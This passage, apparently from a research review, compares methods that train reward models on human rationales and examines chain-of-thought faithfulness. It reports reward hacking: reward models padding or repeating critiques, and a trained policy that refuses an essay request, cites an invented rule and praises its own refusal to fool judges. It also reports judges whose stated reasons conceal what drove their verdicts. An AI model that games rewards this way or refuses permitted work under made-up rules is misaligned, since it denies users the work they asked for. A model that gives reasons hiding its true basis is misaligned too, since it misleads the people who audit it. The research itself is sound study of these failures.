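| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| | | RewardBench 2 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| | | PPE-Preference | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| Zongqi Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Average of seven benchmarks | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| *RightDiff* | Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 71.8 | 76.1 |

The 63.4% figure for RM-NLHF is the average of the seven scores Zongqi Wang and colleagues list for it. They print the average as 64.8%, which would make the gain 3.2 points instead of 1.9. Their averages for the other versions in the comparison match the listed scores, so the 64.8% is probably a mistake, unless one of the seven scores is wrong.

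For Lai and colleagues' smaller model, the rationale reward changed accuracy by less than one point on every dataset, although spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 fell by ten points. A model's reasons can evidently improve without its verdicts improving too. This may be because labels on ordinary preference pairs are noisy, so a model that reasons better has little room to agree with them more often. The largest gains are on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers.

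For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gain on RM-Bench came from chat (68.7% to 74.9%) and code (81.3% to 84.4%), with no gain in mathematics or safety. On JudgeBench's code questions, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 95.2%. Binghai Wang and colleagues argue that a model doesn't learn what makes code correct from verdicts alone. HelpSteer3's comments on code come from annotators with relevant expertise, so they may well contain information that the labels lack.

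That also makes the comparison slightly uneven, because the model with the rationale reward learnt from the annotators' comments and the verdict-only model did not. The results show that the comments are useful, but not that a matching reward is the best way to use them. Training a third model to imitate the same comments would help to separate the effect of the comments from the effect of the reward.

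### A learned grader for pairs without human comments

Of the 164,062 pairs in RM-NLHF's main training set, only 36,255 have human comments, all from HelpSteer3. Zongqi Wang and colleagues tried using the bonus on the pairs with comments and rewarding the verdict alone on the rest, but this worked worse than ignoring the comments altogether. They blame conflicting rewards, which makes sense because a vague critique would lose the bonus on some pairs and go unpenalized on the others.

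Their solution is a second rationale grader, which they call MetaRM, that predicts the reward without a human critique. It is a copy of the reward model with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a number. Before reinforcement learning begins, it practises on eight critiques for each HelpSteer3 pair, learning to predict the reward that the comparison with the human critique would give. Each training step then goes as follows:

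1. The reward model judges some pairs with human comments and some without.
2. GPT-5 mini compares the critiques of the first kind of pair with the human ones, which gives their rewards.
3. The learned grader updates on these new examples.
4. The updated grader predicts a score g for each critique of the second kind of pair. The reward is 1 + max(0, g − 1) if the verdict is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.
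5. The reward model updates on both kinds of pair.

If g is 1.3, a correct verdict earns a reward of 1.3. If g is 0.8, it still earns 1, so a low prediction can remove the bonus but not the reward for the verdict.

The learned grader must keep updating because the reward model's critiques change during training. A grader trained only on early critiques would later have to judge text unlike its training data. The team compared the scores of a frozen grader and an updated one with Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on HelpSteer3's validation set. The frozen grader started out about as accurate as the updated one, then gradually got worse.

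To measure the effect on verdicts, they hid the comments on half of HelpSteer3 and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Reward on the half without comments | Qwen-7B (%) | Llama-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| Verdict plus bonus from a frozen grader | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Verdict plus bonus from an updated grader | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| Updated grader's prediction alone | 55.8 | 61.4 |

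Updating the grader adds less than one point over keeping it frozen, though this experiment lasted only 150 steps, compared with 1,200 for the main training run. Updating it too aggressively lowered the Qwen model's score to 54.1%. The last row shows that relying entirely on the learned grader is risky. Rewarding its prediction alone worked slightly better for Qwen, but Llama's accuracy on RewardBench 2 was only 35.6%, compared with 52.0% when the correct verdict also counted.

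The learned grader must decide from the two answers alone whether a critique would match one it can't see. In the test on hand-labelled critiques, GPT-5 mini did this badly without training. A trained grader should do better, but it might do so partly by recognising how accepted critiques are worded. GRPO can also magnify the grader's errors, because when all the verdicts in a group are correct, tiny differences between the grader's predictions determine which critiques the model learns from.

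The extra training time is moderate. One step took 196 seconds instead of 156 for the seven-billion-parameter model (26% more), and 766 instead of 655 for the 32-billion-parameter model (17% more). GPT-5 mini grades early critiques while the reward model is still writing others. Without this overlap, the smaller model's step would take 289 seconds. At the larger size, GPT-5 mini's grading adds only five seconds, and nearly all the extra time comes from the learned grader, which is as big as the reward model. Using GPT-5 mini also incurs fees.

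### How reward models game a rationale reward

A reward model can learn to get a high rationale score without giving better reasons. Zongqi Wang and colleagues first measured how well the model's critique matched the human one by recall, the share of human arguments it covered. Extra arguments never lower recall, so the model learnt to write huge numbers of them. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

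F1 penalizes this strategy. A model that listed 20 reasons, including all four about the Tips advertisements, would have a recall of 1 but an F1 of only 8/24 ≈ 0.33, too low for the bonus. Late in longer training runs, however, the model began repeating the same critique, and its rationale reward rose while its verdicts got worse. Repetition shouldn't raise the reward if the grader counts each argument once, so the grader was presumably miscounting. The team now tells the grader to check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a score of 0.

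Average precision falls between recall and F1 in how it treats irrelevant reasons. An irrelevant reason lowers the score if it comes before a match, but not if it comes at the end of the list. Binghai Wang and colleagues limit models to five reasons in tests but not during training, so a model in training can add irrelevant reasons or invented faults to the end of its list without lowering its reward.

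*RightDiff* closes this gap by limiting how many claims the grader reads. If the reference has K points and the model makes M claims, the grader reads only the first min(M, K) claims. The rationale score is the sum of their match scores divided by K, and a wrong verdict reduces the whole reward to 0. For the Tips judgement, the grader would read four of the five reasons and give 3/4. If the labels and emoji came first, it would give 2/4. Without the limit, the model listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, and its spurious correctness was 6.8% instead of 5.1%. Letting one vague claim match several reference points raised spurious correctness to 9.4%.

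Rewarding the reasons but not the verdict causes a different problem. When Binghai Wang and colleagues used the rationale reward alone, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. They give no figures, but the result makes sense, because a reward that ignores the verdict doesn't train the model to base it on the faults it has just listed.

In existing models, giving human-like reasons is also a separate skill from giving reasons that fit the verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 covered more of the human reasoning than any other judge they tested, yet its rationales implied its own verdicts only 70.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

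Adding separate rewards for the verdict and the reasons helps, but less than multiplying them. In *RightDiff*, adding the rewards produced 9.8% spurious correctness and 75.8% accuracy on the rebuilt HelpSteer3, compared with 4.6% and 77.7% for multiplying them. Zongqi Wang and colleagues also tried giving their bonus even for wrong verdicts. Average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and similarity to the human critiques stagnated or declined late in training.

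### Better judgement or a learned style

A model trained to satisfy one rationale grader will probably satisfy another that looks for the same things. All three groups used different models for training and testing, but this is a weaker safeguard than it seems:

| Method | Grader during training | Grader in tests |
|---|---|---|
| AP × V | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1 |
| R-Align | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 3 Pro |
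| RM-NLHF | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Lai and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B as the grader for training because it agreed with Gemini 3 Pro more than the other open models did. Since Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference rationales, some of the improvement may come from learning to explain preferences the way Gemini does. The human check of Gemini's grading covered only the untrained Qwen3-14B, so it can't show how accurately Gemini grades a model trained to score well with a similar grader.

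The reference lists may also have shaped the style of the reasons. HelpSteer3's atomic reasons are all criticisms, so a reason that only praises an answer can hardly match one. The reward therefore discourages one-sided praise almost directly, and the fall in such praise to 0.05% shows that training worked, but not that the model compares answers more carefully.

The creative-writing results fit this explanation, since the human reasons in that test set include praise. Rationale Consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25 there, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 on HelpSteer3-Atomic. A model that had simply become better at noticing what people notice should have improved more on creative writing. However, verdict-only training lowered the creative-writing score to 0.17. The combined reward beats verdict-only training by 0.08 on creative writing and 0.16 on HelpSteer3-Atomic, so about half of its advantage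 carries over to a new kind of text and new annotators.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues counted 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in RM-NLHF's critiques, compared with 1,633 in critiques by a verdict-only model. Words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common. These differences could reflect more specific criticism or just a harsher vocabulary.

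Verdict accuracy is the best evidence of better judgement, because no rationale grader helped score the verdicts. A new style of explanation wouldn't by itself raise JudgeBench accuracy by six to nine points. RM-Bench is also useful because it penalises a preference for polished answers. In *RightDiff*'s experiment, verdict-only training raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered it on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 71.8%, as one would expect if the model had learnt a stylistic shortcut. With the rationale reward, both scores rose, to 86.1% and 76.1%. The rationale reward therefore seems to improve judgement as well as style, at least on questions with a checkable answer. There is much less evidence for creative writing, where people most need a judge that shares their reasons.

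*RightDiff*'s references also come from models instead of people. A large Qwen model wrote the training references, and the team kept those that led to the human label and quoted the answers accurately. Another Qwen model prepared the references for the HelpSteer3 test. The accuracy gains are real, but the gains in "human consensus" evidence partly reflect agreement between Qwen models.

Sun and colleagues tested whether human references are necessary at all. Their method, DeCert, breaks a rationale into separate claims and gives it three scores between 0 and 1:

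- soundness, for whether the cited evidence supports the claims
- coverage, for whether the claims deal with the important issues, which another model lists without seeing the rationale
- decision support, for whether the claims are enough to justify the verdict

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, whereas their ordinary average is 0.63. When all eight sampled judgements of a pair have the correct verdict, the team uses DPO to train the model to prefer the best rationale over the worst.

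On HelpSteer3-Atomic, DeCert raised average precision from 0.206 to 0.262, although its training used no human rationales. Without the pairs in which both verdicts were correct, the score reached only 0.221. Training a model to give well-supported reasons also made its reasons more like human ones, and imitation of the human lists can't easily explain this. The effect may still depend partly on a shared focus on specific faults, since the model that lists the important issues looks for errors and unmet requirements. DeCert changed the style of the reasons much less than the matching reward had. One-sided praise fell from 3.6% to 1.7%, and unsupported claims that one answer was more correct fell from 35.0% to 25.1%.

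Sun and colleagues also tested the eight-billion-parameter R-Align model. It scored 72.8% on RM-Bench, slightly below the 73.5% of a Qwen3-8B model they had trained on verdicts alone. On JudgeBench, where they counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right answer in both orders, the two models scored nearly the same, at 48.6% and 48.3%. The models had different training data, so this comparison doesn't replicate Lai and colleagues' experiment, but it is consistent with Lai and colleagues' finding that, at this size, the rationale reward improved the reasons much more than the verdicts.

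## What happens when a language model is trained against these reward models

Reward models are mainly used to train policy models, so the most practical way to test one is to train a policy with it and evaluate the result. Lai and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind, training copies of Qwen3-8B with proximal policy optimisation on prompts from Arena-Human-Preference, a collection of real users' comparisons of chatbots. Another model, STEP3-VL-10B, had already written a reference answer to each prompt. The policy received +1 if the reward model preferred its answer to the reference and −1 otherwise. It also received −1 if its answer exceeded the reference's length by more than a set percentage, which fell from 60% for short references to 40% for long ones.

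The policy learns only from the reward model's verdicts, not from its reasons. Two reward models that gave the same verdicts for different reasons would therefore train the same policy, apart from random variation. Experiments like this can show that a training method makes verdicts more useful, but not that the stated reasons produced those verdicts.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

The reward models Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B differ in accuracy by at most one percentage point on each of Lai and colleagues' three benchmarks. The team trained one policy with each. Both policies earned steadily higher rewards, but only the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests of science, code, instruction following and general tasks. The other policy's average score collapsed.

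Lai and colleagues attribute this to RRM-32B's higher spurious correctness (59.0% against 40.0% on HelpSteer3). They think the policy learnt to exploit the shortcuts behind those verdicts, and they write that high rates of spurious correctness "directly drive policy degeneration". That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on two reward models that also differ in other ways. They don't identify the shortcut, though the length limit makes the simplest candidate, ever longer answers, unlikely.

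The reward models also differ in origin. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, while RRM-32B comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an older Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues found that results dropped sharply when they trained a policy with a reward model built on a different starting model from the policy's, even if the reward model was near the top of their benchmark. All their reward models were scalar, so the effect might be weaker for generative ones. Training a policy with a DeepSeek-derived reward model that gave better reasons would help separate the two explanations.

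A different test of verdicts might also have exposed the problem. Binghai Wang and colleagues reprint a score of 73.1% for RRM-32B on RM-Bench, which penalises reward models for preferring polished answers. An RM-R1 reward model that started from the same DeepSeek model scored 83.9%. So the collapse shows that accuracy on three particular benchmarks can miss a serious weakness, but it doesn't show that every measure of accuracy would miss it.

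### R-Align's results by benchmark

Lai and colleagues then trained six policies under the same conditions, each with a different reward model. The reward models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, each in three versions: without further training, trained on verdicts alone, and trained with R-Align, which rewards a correct verdict only if the rationale also names the decisive factors. Programs or answer keys check the first five benchmarks in the table, and language models judge the next three.

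| Benchmark | Starting policy | 8B, untrained | 8B, verdict-only | 8B, R-Align | 14B, untrained | 14B, verdict-only | 14B, R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 77.6 | 77.7 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 67.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| GPQA-diamond (science) | 60.9 | 59.7 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.8 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
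| IFBench (precise instructions) | 32.0 | 35.0 | 30.3 | 26.9 | 29.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| WildBench (real users' tasks) | 72.8 | 79.4 | 84.3 | 89.2 | 83.7 | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (difficult requests) | 26.5 | 46.6 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 51.0 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 42.9 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 58.6 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Average of all eight | 53.9 | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

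R-Align's policies have the highest average at each size, just over two points above those trained with the verdict-only reward models. They do better in 12 of the 16 direct comparisons, tie in one and do worse in three. Lai and colleagues emphasise that R-Align avoids much of the damage that verdict-only training does to mathematics and code, and most of the figures bear this out. (Their text gives the 8B policy's recovered LiveCodeBench score as 75.4, but that is its AIME24 score. The correct figure is 51.5.)

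None of the six trained policies matches the starting policy's average of 57.8 on the five benchmarks with objective checks. The policy trained with the 14B R-Align reward model comes close at 57.0, and the one trained with the 8B version scores 55.4. Both also score below the starting policy on AIME25. Training with the 8B R-Align reward model lowers the IFBench score from 32.0 to 26.9, the lowest of any policy in the table, whereas using the untrained Qwen3-8B as the reward model raises it to 35.0. IFBench tests whether an answer obeys exact constraints, so a reward model that had become better at noticing missed instructions should have helped.

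All the overall improvement thus comes from the benchmarks that language models judge. On those three, the average rises from 47.4 to 66.8 with the 8B R-Align reward model and to 69.5 with the 14B one. This is partly expected, because the training prompts were general requests and Qwen3-8B was already strong in mathematics and code. Lai and colleagues call the losses an "alignment tax", a common side effect of training on preferences.

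Training a reward model only on verdicts doesn't reliably make it better for training a policy. This training raised the 8B reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained against it averaged half a point less than the one trained against Qwen3-8B without that training. The difference is small and reported without margins of error, but the extra accuracy brought no visible benefit.

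### What seven reward models can show

Lai and colleagues also correlated each policy's average score with its reward model's accuracy and Fidelity Score. The Fidelity Score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. The correlations were weak for accuracy (0.22 to 0.38) and very strong for the Fidelity Score (0.92 to 0.96), so they concluded that the Fidelity Score predicts a reward model's usefulness much better than accuracy does.

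Only seven reward models lie behind these figures: the six in the table above and RRM-32B. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores without RRM-32B changes the comparison considerably:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity Score, all seven | Fidelity Score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
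| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The Fidelity Score is still the better predictor, but accuracy no longer looks like a poor one. Most of the difference between them comes from one reward model, whose different origin might also explain its failure. A policy average of about 54.8 for RRM-32B reproduces five of the six published correlations. That would be 4.3 points below the policy trained with Qwen3-14B but slightly above the starting policy, so the collapse may have erased earlier gains without doing much further harm.

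The correlations are also very uncertain because they rest on only seven reward models. For HelpSteer3, the ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy and from 0.68 to 0.99 for the Fidelity Score. Even these intervals are too narrow, because six of the seven reward models are versions of two Qwen3 models and so are not independent. The two R-Align versions have the highest Fidelity Scores and trained the best policies, so any other benefit of R-Align would also look like a benefit of fidelity.

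Verdict-only training lowered Qwen3-14B's Fidelity Score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the average score of the policy trained against it rose slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4. If poor reasons harmed the policy as much as the correlation suggests, its average should have fallen. The correlations make the Fidelity Score a promising predictor of policy performance when Qwen3 reward models train a Qwen3 policy, but they don't show that it works for other model families.

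In a much larger sample, Malik and colleagues found that the usefulness of accuracy depends on how developers use the reward model. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with results when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. When 17 reward models were used for proximal policy optimisation, accuracy helped to identify the weak ones, but all those scoring between about 50% and 69% trained similarly good policies, provided they matched the policy's origin and training prompts. This supports Lai and colleagues' doubts about accuracy, though Malik and colleagues didn't measure reasons.

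### Results on Arena-Hard

The other two teams tested their policies mainly on Arena-Hard v2. Binghai Wang and colleagues lightly fine-tuned Qwen-30B-A3B-Base, then trained it with GRPO for 90 steps, once against their verdict-only reward model and once against the one trained to match human atomic reasons. The table shows each policy's win rate against Arena-Hard's baseline answers, in percent, with the published uncertainty intervals.

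| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6 (11.0 to 13.9) | 41.1 (38.8 to 43.3) |
| With the verdict-only reward model | 19.1 (17.5 to 20.9) | 62.0 (60.3 to 63.6) |
| With the rationale-trained reward model | 21.2 (19.6 to 23.4) | 69.1 (67.5 to 71.0) |

The seven-point gain in creative writing is clear, but the two-point difference on hard prompts could be chance because the intervals overlap. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs. Binghai Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as word limits, that a verdict-only reward model doesn't check carefully. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

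Zongqi Wang and colleagues compared two policies directly with each other. Both started as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and had 100 steps of GRPO on HelpSteer3 prompts. One learnt from the 7B RM-NLHF reward model, which earns a bonus for critiques that resemble human ones, and the other from a verdict-only version. Because these reward models only compare pairs, the team ran a double-elimination tournament among the answers to each prompt and converted the results into scores. Four language models then judged the finished policies on Arena-Hard v2:

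| Judge | RM-NLHF policy wins (%) | Verdict-only policy wins (%) | Tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7 | 34.4 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0 | 37.7 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 49.5 | 44.0 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 11.2 |
| Average | 52.3 | 39.4 | 8.3 |

All four judges favour the RM-NLHF policy, but its lead ranges from under 6 points to 23. Without margins of error, the two small leads are hard to distinguish from chance. The RM-NLHF policy wrote shorter answers than the other policy throughout training, so the judges can't have preferred it simply for writing longer answers.

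### How a policy can fool the judges

High scores from language models don't guarantee good answers, even when several judges agree. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show this most clearly in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the ideal judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its 0-to-9 scores. They then used the smaller judges to train policies for up to 1,200 steps and had GPT-OSS-120B score the results.

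Two of the judges started from Qwen3-4B and agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost equally well (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.86 and 0.85). One was first trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, while the other was trained only on its scores. Policies trained with the first judge eventually got very high scores from GPT-OSS-120B, but those trained with the second got high scores only from that judge. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B showed a similar pattern, but these two judges started from the same model, so this comparison is better evidence that equally accurate judges can train very different policies.

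The successful policies, however, had learnt to exploit the judge's weaknesses rather than write better answers. When asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, marked the response as finished and then added a note praising its own refusal. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers and found this strategy in all of them. It also worked on Arena-Hard v2 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, where the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. GPT-4.1 thus shared these weaknesses with the strong judge whose reasoning the reward model had learnt to imitate.

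Rubrics didn't prevent the problem either. Liu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write a rubric for each request, and gave these rubrics to a 14B judge that scores without reasoning. The judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B rose from 0.88 to 0.90, but policies trained against it still learnt to earn high rewards from it while the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave them fell.

The R-Align policies can't be refusing everything, since they still solve most of the AIME problems. The other two teams trained their policies for at most 100 steps, whereas Liu and colleagues' policies took about 700 to 1,000 steps to start improving rapidly. Outright deception of the judges is therefore unlikely to explain the published gains, but part of the gains could come from policies learning whatever style language models rate highly. None of the three teams reports having people compare the policies' answers, which would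 be the natural test for reward models trained to reason like people.

### Choosing and editing answers

Zongqi Wang and colleagues also used their reward models for best-of-N selection, without training a policy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B generated N answers, and the reward model picked one through a tournament. Two of the benchmarks, MATH500 and HumanEval+ (programming), score answers with objective checks rather than a language model's judgment.

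| Method | Reward model | MATH500 (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | Arena-Hard v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | None | 62.9 | 77.1 | 3.4 |
| Best of 2 | Verdict-only | 63.7 | 76.3 | 3.7 |
| | RM-NLHF | 64.9 | 77.0 | 3.6 |
| Best of 4 | Verdict-only | 65.5 | 75.8 | 3.9 |
| | RM-NLHF | 66.8 | 81.0 | 3.9 |
| Best of 8 | Verdict-only | 66.0 | 75.0 | 4.3 |
| | RM-NLHF | 67.6 | 86.0 | 4.6 |
| Editing from critiques | Verdict-only | 67.0 | 82.3 | 6.6 |
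| | RM-NLHF | 68.4 | 87.2 | 7.0 |

The programming result is the best evidence in this section that a rationale reward improves verdicts. As the number of answers grew, the verdict-only model's choices became slightly worse than a random pick, while RM-NLHF's became much better. With eight answers, RM-NLHF's choices solved 18 more of the 164 problems. The gain in mathematics is small but consistent. On Arena-Hard, the verdict-only model was marginally ahead with two and four answers, but the differences are too small to matter.

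In the editing test, RM-NLHF selected the two best answers, each reward model wrote a critique of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new answer with instructions to make only the changes the critique called for. Gemini solved eight more programming problems with RM-NLHF's critiques than with the verdict-only model's. It could have solved far more than 68% of the mathematics problems by itself, so it apparently followed the critiques instead of starting again.

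RM-NLHF's critiques therefore seem to contain more useful information, at least about code. But Gemini makes its edits without the reward model's verdict, which is the only part of the output that reinforcement learning uses to train a policy. A critique could correctly identify a bug and help Gemini fix it even if the reward model had chosen between the two programs based on their formatting.

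## Testing whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

A reward model could learn to give the reasons people would give and still choose the better response by length. A rationale reward wouldn't detect this, because it only compares what the model writes with a reference text. Two reward models that write the same rationales and verdicts on every training pair therefore earn the same reward, even if one decides by the missing house number and the other by length.

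Multiplying the rationale score by the verdict score doesn't ensure that the stated reasons produce the verdict. When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons alone, some verdicts contradicted the stated reasons. Multiplying the scores discourages such contradictions, but a verdict can agree with the stated reasons even if they played no part in producing it.

In *Omni-Reward* (2025), writing a critique first made weaker generative reward models more accurate, but it did little for stronger ones and sometimes made them slightly worse. Strong models may therefore not need the critique, so the presence of a rationale is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it. Testing for that dependence requires changing something, such as the rationale, and seeing what happens to the verdict.

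### Interventions on written reasoning

Most of the methods come from research on chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted hints in prompts and found that models often followed them while giving other reasons. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Chen, Benton and colleagues used hints again in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that newer models, trained to reason at length, also often failed to mention hints that had clearly changed their answers.

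These studies and their successors use four main interventions:

- Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer. If the answer is the same as with the full text, the missing part made no difference.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.
- Replace the reasoning with filler, such as three dots.
- Plant a hint that points to a particular answer, keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

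The first three tests check whether the text influences the answer, while planting a hint checks whether the text mentions an influence the experimenter already knows about.

Truncating a model's reasoning might change its answer just because the truncated text looks odd. *Why2Speak* (2026) therefore compares complete reasoning, truncated reasoning and neutral filler, to separate dependence on the content from dependence on the format. A model that resists a planted mistake may have noticed and corrected it rather than ignored the text. *RFEval* (2026) counts a response as faithful if the model openly corrects the flawed reasoning, but not if it corrects the flaw silently.

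A model's answer can also depend on its written justification even when the model settled on the answer first. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) demonstrates this with fact-checking by a masked diffusion model, a language model that can fill in text in any order. The researchers fixed a wrong verdict and let the model write the justification around it. In 44% of cases the justification supported the correct verdict anyway. In 37% it defended the wrong one with faulty logic, and in 13% with invented facts. When the researchers supplied these corrupted justifications and asked only for the verdict, the verdict depended strongly on their quality. In normal use, however, the model commits to a verdict within the first few steps and then writes a justification, which it goes on to use.

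Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave language models pairs of answers to judge. They added invented labels as hints, such as "written recently (in 2025)" for one answer and "written a long time ago (in 1950)" for the other, and then swapped the labels. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, judged 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative writing under each condition.

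On creative writing, swapping the dates changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer by 71 percentage points, but its reasons never mentioned the dates. Labels about the authors' education shifted Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points, and 13% of its reasons mentioned those labels. Gender labels never shifted any model's choices by more than six points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Mentioning a label also doesn't prove that it affected the choice. On the factual pairs, 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons mentioned the authors' ethnicity, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only three points.

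Marioriyad and colleagues define their shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but in their tables they report the change in how often a judge picks the first answer. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the second measure, so it can hide some instability. The required output also puts the choice before the reason, so a judge that follows the format has chosen before it starts to explain. Generative reward models write their reasons first and might do better.

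### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. They first reproduced the usual result by giving three small models a hint, which was either a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata containing the answer, or black squares beside the answers in worked examples. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. They then tested these apparently unfaithful explanations in other ways.

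Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so some of the reasoning texts had clearly influenced the answer. This is only a partial defence, because where the figure was 20%, the other 80% of the texts failed both tests.

They then sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 responses, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. For the other kinds of hint, it hardly rose with more responses. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the models reason about the professor's opinion but don't always write it down. Even so, a model that mentioned the hint in 13% of its responses would reach about 0.9 with 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), while someone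 who read one rationale per verdict would miss the hint 87% of the time.

Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer:

direct effect = P(hinted answer, given the question with the hint and the original reasoning) − P(hinted answer, given the original question and reasoning)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the original question and the reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer, given the original question and reasoning)

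When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The text therefore carried some of the hint's influence. The language model that checked for mentions had only 36% precision and 31% recall. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler test on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusion.

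A rationale's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that the rationale had no effect on the verdict. But even a rationale that does affect the verdict can leave someone auditing a reward model unaware of the preference behind it. Suppose a preference for long answers leads a reward model to write "A is more thorough", and that sentence then produces the verdict. The developer still doesn't learn about the preference for length.

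### Labels on equally good summaries

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges' verdicts and explanations change when only the labels do. In most of their experiments, one language model wrote two paraphrased summaries of the same document, so neither was clearly better. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges were five open models with seven to nine billion parameters, and each compared 1,000 pairs under five conditions:

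- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: summary 1 has the label "LLM" and summary 2 the label "TradML", for traditional machine learning. For these pairs, the second label isn't actually true.
- Flip: the labels change places.
- Placebo: the summaries carry credible-looking badges that contain no information.
- Reveal-after: the judge gives a verdict with the flipped labels, sees the "true" ones, and gives another.

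The judges worked under three sets of instructions. The plain set asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The second told judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, required judges to write notes on each criterion, quoting the texts. The notes were then locked, and judges had to base their scores and verdicts on them alone. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed after the reveal.

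| Judge | Plain | Criteria | Evidence locked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 80 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 76 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 82 | 18 |
| Zephyr-7B | 82 | 80 | 15 |

The high figures are hard to attribute to the labels themselves. With plain instructions, Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs, under both the true and the flipped labels. Flipping the labels therefore changed none of their verdicts, yet 76% and 82% of their verdicts changed after the reveal. They may have been reacting to the correction or to being asked for a second verdict. Tapwal and colleagues describe no condition in which judges answer twice without a reveal, so their experiment can't separate these explanations.

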